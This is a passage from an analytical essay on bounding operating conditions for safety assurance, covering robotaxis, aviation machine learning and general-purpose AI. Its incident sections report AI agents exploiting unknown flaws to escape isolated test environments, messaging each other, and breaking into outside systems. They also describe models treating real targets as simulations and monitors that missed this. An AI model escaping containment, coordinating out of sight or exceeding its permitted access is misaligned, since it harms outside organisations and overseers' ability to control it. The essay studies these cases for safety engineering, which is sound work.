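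The third condition affects the probability calculation for guards. Suppose a guard misses one in a million ways of crossing its boundary. A system that drifts towards the boundary only by accident may never hit on that one, but a system that tries one way after another and keeps whatever works is much more likely to find it. The bound p × q also assumes that the main system is no more likely to cause trouble when the guard has a fault. An agent that probes the boundary and presses on wherever it finds a gap violates this assumption. It can do this without being hostile if the easiest solution to its task lies across the boundary.

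### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI relied on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access to contain the agents, and it meant them to work separately. The agents could install software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used them to get online. They also used the service to exchange messages and share their findings. They went to Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks.

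OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May one of its teams saw an agent take part in the messaging and agents get internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to one of the evaluations, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. A week later the agents overloaded the package service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

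The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Another alert, on 19 July, started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in a day later. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the events of May and June. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

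OpenAI then stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, which it had never intended to release. It removed the package service from the test environment, required stronger isolation for risky code and added a second, separate layer of network controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that monitors must now read the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are paged for the most severe alerts and are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI still aims to make shutdown fully automatic.

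The company also blames tasks that had no safe exit. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI is now training its models to say that a task is broken, ask for clarification or stop. If this works, an agent will have a safe state that it can enter without a guard.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be right, but a guard has to hold against an agent searching for a way through, whatever the agent's purpose. OpenAI also found agents that read the messages and declined to join in, but this didn't protect Hugging Face because other agents carried on.

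### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six test runs Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic and the outside partner that built the environments both believed there was no internet access, and the models were told the same in their instructions.

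Anthropic found these runs by reviewing 141,006 records. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records the first search had missed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a follow-up letter to the company that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

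These models didn't have to break out of anything, so at first the cases seem to offer little evidence about whether a system tries to cross its boundary. Anthropic initially described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly.

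In the assessment's experiments, researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. When Claude Mythos 5 was given clearer evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped during the original test after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which again suggests that it can be dangerous to leave a model without a safe way to stop.

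In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, check that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to give the model limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling it that it has no access. The old wording was an environment assumption, and when it turned out to be false, the model had a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

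Anthropic had to adapt the classifier before using it in training, because a model that trains alongside a guard may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the forbidden action. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a harmless version of this problem in cars, where the main system has to plan its driving to avoid triggering the emergency brake. Engineers want the planner to do this by slowing down earlier, but it would be dangerous if it instead learned which obstacles the radar misses.

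### How far better boundaries would help

Engineers can measure whether a virtual computer can connect to the internet and which tools an agent may use, just as they can measure the pressure in a reactor. They can also test these boundaries, repair them and add more. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the instructions and controls from its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

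These figures are the developers' own, and OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but its monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

The reply is mostly right for isolated tests. Many tests need no outside connection, and stopping one early harms nobody. Developers could demand evidence of isolation before a run begins, perhaps as part of a safety case for the run. But a measurable boundary may still have flaws. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. As agents get better at finding such flaws, engineers have to build the same boundary to a higher standard.

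OpenAI uses several independent controls. But as with redundant programs that vote on a result, nobody can show that the controls fail independently. An agent that gets past one control may find passwords or permissions that help it get past the next.

The reply works less well for agents in ordinary use, because the office agent needs its connections and no network setting can determine what it is entitled to do with them. A similar problem arose in a test that Anthropic mentions. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because some internet use was allowed, a guard would have had to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

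None of these cases shows how often agents exceed their limits in everyday work, because the companies had asked the models to attack computer systems and had removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate is for attack exercises, and the search that found the six runs was incomplete. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern".

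The cases are better evidence about the people who were supposed to enforce the boundaries. Both companies were running tests they knew were risky, and both were wrong about what their agents could reach. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents a week after it ended. Anthropic took about three months to discover an incident from April and about seven months to discover the one from January.

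## Self-driving cars and learned components in aircraft

A robotaxi's operating conditions are harder to bound than a lift controller's but easier to bound than an office agent's. It drives on public streets among cyclists, fire engines and people who behave oddly, so nobody can list everything it will encounter. But it has only one task, and its developer declares in advance where and in which conditions it may drive. Companies have run robotaxis long enough to show how well declared limits work in an open environment. Aircraft makers want to use machine learning in a more controlled setting, and their regulators are still writing the rules.

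### What an operational design domain contains

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its definition of the operational design domain (ODD) includes limits on location, roads, traffic, weather and time of day. At Level 3, the system drives within its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Robotaxis are at Level 4, where the system can't rely on a person to take over. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a competent human could.

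ISO 34503 (2023) gives developers a common vocabulary for writing an operational design domain (ODD). It sorts conditions into three main groups: scenery, such as road types, junctions and temporary roadworks; the environment, such as rain, dust, light and radio connections; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the car's own speed. A simple ODD might allow driving on streets in one part of Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in light rain but not snow.

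Developers who define a car's operational design domain (ODD) also have to decide how to treat conditions it doesn't mention, such as a herd of goats on the road. If unlisted conditions count as inside the ODD, the developers have claimed that the car can handle goats, even though they never considered them. Treating unlisted conditions as outside, an explicit closed-world assumption, is more cautious. But this only helps if the car can detect that it has met something unlisted, and a car that misclassifies the goats as bushes will keep driving under either rule.

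When a car leaves its ODD or something breaks, a Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. It is the car's version of a safe state, but it is less dependable than a stopped train because a car with no hard shoulder to pull onto may have to stop in a traffic lane.

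### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software. A car with no such fault can still misread a scene, and ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of that kind. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness, such as low sun behind a white lorry. They use verification to show that the car handles the known hazardous scenarios, and validation to search for unknown ones through simulation, random variation and road tests. The risk that remains after this work must be acceptable.

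The search is hard because conditions interact. Hodge and colleagues note that an obstacle in one place may be dangerous only if other obstacles stand in certain other places. Just 20 features of a scene, with five possible values each, give about 95 trillion combinations. Their method uses a language model to propose unusual scenarios, runs these in a simulator, and generates variations on the ones that cause trouble. This can turn many unknown scenarios into known ones, but it doesn't measure how many remain unknown.

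UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that Philip Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and work through long lists of topics that earlier teams have overlooked. It sets no road test or pass mark. Developers must argue that the ODD is adequately described, that the car can detect when it is leaving the ODD, and that it will then behave safely. They must also measure whether the argument's assumptions hold in service. If a safety case assumes that cars recognise closed roads, for instance, the operator should count how often they drive into one, because a high count would refute the assumption even if nobody had been hurt.

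### Rare events that keep arriving

Suppose a fleet records unusual events over a million miles, sorts them into types, and finds 50 types that occurred exactly once, such as a mattress sliding off a van. I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much is still missing from such a record in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of miles, then

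P(new type in the next mile) ≈ n₁/N = 50/1,000,000 = 5 × 10^-5

This is because a mile picked at random from the record can stand in for the next mile. That mile contains a new type of event only if the type occurs nowhere else in the record, which is true of 50 of the million miles.

The fleet should therefore encounter a new type about every 20,000 miles, or about 100 a week at first if it drives two million miles a week. Engineers can fix the car's response to each one, but new types may become rarer only slowly. If ten million miles yield 200 types seen exactly once, the chance of encountering a new type is still 2 × 10^-5 per mile, so ten times as much driving has reduced it by a factor of only 2.5.

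The formula counts harmless new types of event as well as hazardous ones. If one new type in 1,000 kills someone, the initial rate means a death every 20 million miles, compared with about one every 92 million miles for American drivers in 2013. If one in 100,000 does, it means a death every two billion miles, and new types would add little to the danger. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. It assumes that the next mile comes from the same operational profile as earlier ones, so a first winter in Denver would need its own record.

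### Tempe and San Francisco

Some of the worst surprises have come from ordinary situations. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's developers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it detected the danger, it waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to reduce false alarms.

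Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied instead on the operator behind the wheel, who was watching a programme on her phone. The safety argument had at least two false premises, that pedestrians cross only at crossings and that the operator watches the road. Any city driver could have challenged the first premise, so the Good–Turing estimate has little to do with this crash.

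The crash on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco involved a much rarer sequence. A human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reduce the risk, but it made her injuries worse because it rested on the assumption that nobody was under the car.

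California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to InsideEVs, the DMV said that Cruise had not at first disclosed all the video of the crash. A regulator can correct a false assumption only if the company reports what happened, and in this case the most informative part of the crash came after the first impact.

### Waymo's record

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. This figure comes from applying the 3/p formula for failure-free testing to the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the cars' death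 rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has now almost reached the smaller figure. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It says this is still too few for a statistically significant result about deaths, so it compares more frequent outcomes:

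| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that American law requires, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

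Waymo did the analysis itself, but reviewers at scientific journals have approved the method and anyone can download the data. Comparing new cars with old ones might explain some of Waymo's advantage, but probably not most of it. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The study had not yet been peer reviewed when Waymo described it.

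The percentage reductions vary a lot between cities, mainly because human crash rates do. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reductions are 90% and 65%. The average reduction of 82% is therefore a poor forecast for another city, although Waymo's rate has been fairly stable across the five cities.

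The figures also combine miles from all the software versions Waymo has used. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. But if a reliability claim applies only to the version tested, as Daniels and Tudor hold, the latest release has a much shorter record than 271 million miles. Waymo relies on a separate safety case to approve each new version.

### Widening the service area

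Waymo widens its envelope in stages. In a new city it first drives with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but with only employees as passengers. In Dallas, Waymo says it next carried nearly 150,000 people from a waiting list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone. It was then about to start driverless tests on the city's freeways, the last step before offering those routes to the public. This resembles the bootstrapping that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, provided that the safety case justifies enough confidence at each step.

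Most of the problems behind recalls concern particular conditions, not whole cities. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means changing their software or operating limits without bringing them back to a garage.

In late 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had passed stopped school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district had listed 19 violations, and at least five more after Waymo said it had fixed the software. In November 2026 federal regulators opened a new inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

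In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected a flooded lane and slowed down, but drove into it. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* says the company narrowed its operations as an interim remedy, with tighter weather limits and changes to its maps. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

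Freeways have been the hardest extension so far. Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in 2025 and suspended them in May 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that its cars had driven into closed freeway sections at least 13 times. Service began to return in late July, but from 1 October, 11 more cars entered closed lanes. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to avoid such closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Two days later, the California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country and recalled about 4,500 cars.

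None of these freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo's surface-street service continues. The news reports don't give the number of freeway miles, so nobody can calculate from them how often the cars made this mistake. Roadworks are in the ISO 34503 vocabulary, and Waymo had known since at least May that its cars mishandled them, so under ISO 21448 the closed lanes would count as a known hazard that the developer hasn't yet controlled.

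They also show how hard it can be to enforce an ODD. Waymo can reliably keep its cars off freeways because a map shows where the freeways are. To keep them out of closed lanes, it needs either current information about every closure or cars that recognise cones and signs, and recognising them depends on the same perception that failed.

### How far the record extends

Assurance can weaken gradually when the new conditions resemble the old ones. A second city with similar streets mostly changes how often the car encounters each kind of situation, and the bound on changed operational profiles limits how much that change can raise the failure rate. Waymo's injury rates in its five areas, all between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, are consistent with this.

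For freeways and snow the bound gives no guarantee, as with the earthquakes in the lift example, because the published comparison contains no freeways and no appreciable snow. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's miles moved to freeways, and serious crashes there happened 0.21 times per million miles. Its overall rate would be

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.03

or three times the present one, even if surface streets stayed as safe as they are now. The freeway figure is made up, but it illustrates how an extension that looks small on a map could account for most of the risk.

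It is hard to tell how much of Waymo's record is due to geographic limits, since Waymo hasn't tried driving everywhere. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation of the data. The benchmark comes from the same places, so the restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair there, but it does limit what can be concluded about other places, such as rural Montana.

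The system also includes remote staff. When a car's software is uncertain, it can request information about the car's surroundings from a person, and Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash figures don't separate trips with such help from trips without it, so although they are a fair way to judge the service, including its staff, they are a poor guide to what the software could do alone.

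During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis met dark traffic lights and stopped in traffic. Waymo later said that a surge of requests to its remote staff had delayed the replies. Waiting for a reply is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but when hundreds of cars wait at once, they block the roads, including for fire engines. A safety argument that treats each car's request as independent does not account for this risk.

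California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets out standards for remote staff and rules requiring cars to leave or avoid certain zones during an emergency. Officials can use these zones to reduce the area where cars may operate at short notice. This is possible because a few companies control every robotaxi on the road and know where each one is.

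### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators are starting from much narrower uses. For example, a neural network might use camera images to help pilots find the runway during an approach. DO-178C calls for developers to trace software to its requirements, but nobody can trace a network's millions of learned parameters to individual requirements. The training data therefore takes over part of the requirements' role, and the ODD determines what the data must cover, such as distances, approach angles, light and visibility.

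The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its rules in steps. Its 2024 guidance, Issue 02, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. Developers define an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the learned component. They must then show that their data represent the ODD, and must monitor whether inputs stay within it during use. EASA says the aim is to show that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

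This guidance isn't yet binding law. In November 2025, EASA published a first formal proposal for general requirements. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a further edition of the guidance, Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's work covers AI built for specific jobs, and EASA considers artificial general intelligence beyond what anyone can currently certify.

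SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard for developing such components, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The drafts concentrate on networks that developers train before approval and then freeze, so the component doesn't keep learning in flight. Developers would have to specify the component's ODD, derive data requirements from it, and verify the trained model across it. Freezing the model avoids one of the problems with general-purpose AI, since the approved version stays in place until the developer seeks approval for another.

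### Deriving the ODD from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) early in development, and they can miss how conditions depend on each other. A safe landing speed, for example, varies with weather and visibility, so separate ranges for the three would allow some dangerous combinations. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data recorded during operation instead.

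Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter, such as altitude or speed. The method surrounds every point with a smooth bump whose height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, let αᵢ(x) be the height of the bump around point i. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

and x is inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. If two nearby records give heights of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, x would be inside, although neither record would be enough alone. Developers set the threshold using held-out data and a stated limit on how often the method may wrongly exclude valid conditions. They can also supply conditions known to be outside, and the method shrinks the nearby bumps until it excludes them.

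Christensen and colleagues tested this method on artificial examples and one real aviation problem. The same data always produce the same ODD, which is useful to a certifier, and a monitor can calculate the score in flight. The method may also find a gap in the middle of the data that a simple list of ranges would include in the ODD.

Records from a region show that the aircraft has operated there, but engineers still have to show that the component works safely there. The method deliberately ignores how often each condition occurred, so it produces an operating envelope without an operational profile, and engineers need both to estimate a failure rate. Someone also has to choose the parameters, and may omit an important one. If Waymo built an ODD this way from speed, light and rainfall on open freeways, a lane closed by cones could still get a high score, because none of the three measurements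 would be unusual.

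## Ways of setting limits for general-purpose AI

The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what it will be used for, unlike engineers who derive an operational design domain from flight data, so researchers and companies have proposed other kinds of limit. A developer might restrict what people use the model for, what it is able to do, or where it runs. Some researchers want to prove a system safe within a mathematical description of the world. A developer could also set no boundary and rely on the model's training and on society's ability to repair any damage.

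### Limiting the application

Many AI auditors test a system's general properties without asking where the system will be used. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that without an operating envelope, the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate because the models have too many possible applications. She compares this with aviation, where an authority issues a type certificate for a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements, not for a "generic" vehicle in every domain. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

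Engines complicate the comparison because they get their own type certificates and manufacturers fit the same engine to several kinds of aircraft. But an engine does the same job in all of them, and its certificate includes limits on things like temperature and rotation speed that the aircraft's designers must respect.

To describe the envelope of an AI system, Khlaaf proposes five categories:

- Application: the field of use, such as health, law or journalism.
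- Users and agents: the people who use the model, supervise it, label its data or are the subject of its decisions.
- Vector: the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data, the source code or a sensor.
- Protected characteristics: race, age, disability and others.
- Assets: what the organisation has to protect, such as data, money and computing equipment.

Assessors choose an application and then look for hazards that arise when the categories interact. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If its training data contain too few pictures of darker skin, it may miss cancers in patients who aren't white. The entry for this hazard combines health, an end user, training data, race and the data asset. Khlaaf rates it as critical and probable, the second-highest level on each of her scales. The procedure is laborious even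 for one application, because her lists of 8 kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset make 1,064 combinations, not counting the vectors.

These categories differ from those in a car's ODD. A car can be programmed not to drive in snow, but a hospital can hardly exclude patients with dark skin from a program's operating conditions, except temporarily, until the developers fix the program. Most of the categories therefore help to identify hazards, while the limit itself depends mostly on the application and its users. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard. She points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

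Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, fit assessments of this kind into a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top claim is that the benefits and risks of using the system are fairly distributed. Supporting arguments cover the whole system, including the people who work with it, and each AI model inside it. Developers must argue that the system is safe both within its defined operating context and outside it, where people will often use a general-purpose model.

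Their example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what engineers can do once they know the context. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system that recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose are dangerous, so the researchers checked for them. The system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. After the researchers gave the system information about the relative change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, the figure fell to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but it is clear which hazard the figure measures and what would count as a good result.

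A hospital that rents a general-purpose model can't retrain it in this way. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) is written for engineers with the same limitation, who build closed models into safety-critical products. It warns that such models can exceed the "context-specific bounds" of established assurance methods.

The hospital can still constrain the model from outside, for instance by making it answer only from documents that the hospital supplies. Bloomfield and Rushby think this makes the model less likely to invent content, although the search may fetch the wrong document. They cite a procedure in which a language model extracts data from materials science papers, repeatedly criticising and correcting its own work, with a precision of around 90%. About one entry in ten is therefore wrong, which may be acceptable in a database that researchers will check anyway,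 but not in a list of doses.

Car makers have long bought components from suppliers who don't know which car the components will go into. ISO 26262 has a procedure for this, called the safety element out of context. The supplier writes down assumptions about the future car and develops the component to be safe if they hold. For example, the supplier of a chip that controls brakes might assume that the chip stays below 125 °C, that a separate circuit restarts it if it freezes, and that the braking system can tolerate a delay of 20 milliseconds. The car maker then has to check each assumption against the actual design. If the brakes can tolerate only 10 milliseconds, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover this car, and somebody has to change either the car or the chip.

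A model's developer could similarly state that its evidence holds for, say, questions in English, provided that a person reads every answer and the model can't make payments. The hospital would then know what to check. However, the chip's supplier also promises specific behaviour under the assumed conditions, and nobody can yet make a comparable promise about a language model's answers. An acceptable use policy doesn't fill this gap, because it prohibits some uses without guaranteeing how the model will behave in the others. A hosted model, unlike the chip, may also change after the hospital has checked it.

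Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that model developers provide programming interfaces through which application builders can attach their own checks. A general-purpose filter inside the model often lacks the information needed to judge a request. If someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, for instance, the filter can't distinguish a foreign student who wants help with grammar from a plagiarist, but a university that builds its own writing assistant can find out which one is asking.

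### Limiting the capability

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which is the safety of a system in its context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the model itself, for example whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Habli and colleagues compare a dangerous capability to a common cause failure, in which one fault affects many parts of a system, because the capability is a problem in every application of the model.

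An inability argument makes use of this. If causing a certain harm with a model requires a capability that the model lacks, nobody can use the model to cause that harm. The developer doesn't need to know who the users are or what they will ask, so the argument avoids the endless list of tasks that made the office agent hard to analyse.

Habli and colleagues adapt a scheme that Clymer and colleagues published in 2024. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that the risk is reduced by a control outside the model, the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or supervision by a credible AI adviser. Developers' capability thresholds mark the point at which they can no longer argue inability and need stronger safeguards. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for instance, concerns whether a model would significantly help a non-expert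 develop known biological threats, compared with other means.

To support an inability argument, the developer needs tasks that any model with the capability would pass, and evidence that this model fails them. The developer also has to show that the testers tried hard enough, with good tools and instructions, and that the model wasn't concealing its ability. If a model attacks a practice network 300 times without success, the formula for failure-free tests, with successful attacks counted as failures, gives 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

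Bloomfield and Rushby consider the usual evidence far too weak for harms of this size. They note that assuring Level A aircraft software typically costs more than developing it, whereas AI developers check whether models could help with weapons by using red teams, groups of testers who try to elicit harmful behaviour.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize how developers and researchers build these arguments. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In the example above, someone would have to explain why 300 failures on one practice network are informative about all other networks. They also object that developers call a model safe because testing found no problems. Aerospace engineers test how propellers cope with bird strikes, but their case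 for safety also depends on earlier design decisions made to reduce the danger.

A capability does no harm by itself. Habli and colleagues point out that the biological threshold presupposes a non-expert who wants to hurt people and can get the materials. The threshold therefore includes assumptions about the environment. If the materials became easier to buy, a model just below the threshold would become more dangerous without changing.

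An inability argument also stops holding when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. It could then no longer argue that its best model was unable to do serious damage in this field. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

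The safety claim now depends on those refusals and on the choice of testers. Engineers have to find out how reliably the model refuses, whether users can disguise a request, and what the testers might do. Under the inability argument, they could ignore users and requests. One negative finding covers every copy of a model below the threshold, but above it each deployment needs working safeguards, and a stolen copy without them would be enough to cause the harm.

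Many ordinary harms involve no dangerous capability. For example, a model that mixes up two patients' prescriptions would do less harm if it were more capable. Habli and colleagues therefore ask developers both to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and to assess the safety risk as soon as they know the context of use.

### Limiting the setting

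Before releasing a model, a developer controls almost everything about the model's environment. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Each would argue that a particular model, training on particular computers with particular tools, won't cause serious harm during the run.

This is much closer to the lift designers' situation. The developer chose the computers and their connections, so its engineers can list every intended route to the outside and test whether it is closed. They would also need evidence that monitors will detect an escape, that someone has the authority to stop the run, and that the model can safely give up on a task. Anthropic wrongly believed that its test environments had no internet access. That belief would have been an explicit premise, and a simple connection test could have refuted it. An unknown flaw in a permitted service, like the one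 OpenAI's agents exploited, is harder to catch because the list of routes would look complete without it.

A model also becomes more capable during training, whereas a lift's controller doesn't change while the lift is running. If engineers test the isolation against the model on day 1, they learn little about whether it will hold on day 50. The safety case therefore needs repeated tests, a limit on the amount of training between them, and a rule for when to stop training. In a 60-day run with a test every ten days, the model may have up to ten days of training that the latest test didn't cover.

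Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages of development, such as the "pretraining safety case" proposed by Hilton and colleagues, because decisions made at one stage affect the others. Suppose a company trains a model in isolation on tasks that it can complete only by getting around a restriction. If the isolation holds, the training run causes no harm and its safety case was correct. But the model may have learned to get around restrictions before the company releases it to customers.

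One proposal is a safety case that begins before development and continues until the system goes out of service. For example, developers could change the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. Before anyone builds a new design, managers could also consider whether it would make a model's reasoning too hard to follow. Unlike isolation, these decisions affect the model itself.

However, a company has to decide whether to start a training run long before it has a finished model to examine, so the run seems to need its own safety case. The objection is much weaker if the later safety case for release has to consider what the model was trained to do and what happened during training.

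A bigger worry is that the safety case becomes a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to bring together evidence about risk from the whole development process. That describes a good safety case, but a company that has reserved thousands of expensive chips for a run has a strong motive to accept a weak argument. The reply would be more convincing if someone outside the company could refuse permission for the run.

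### Limiting the world model

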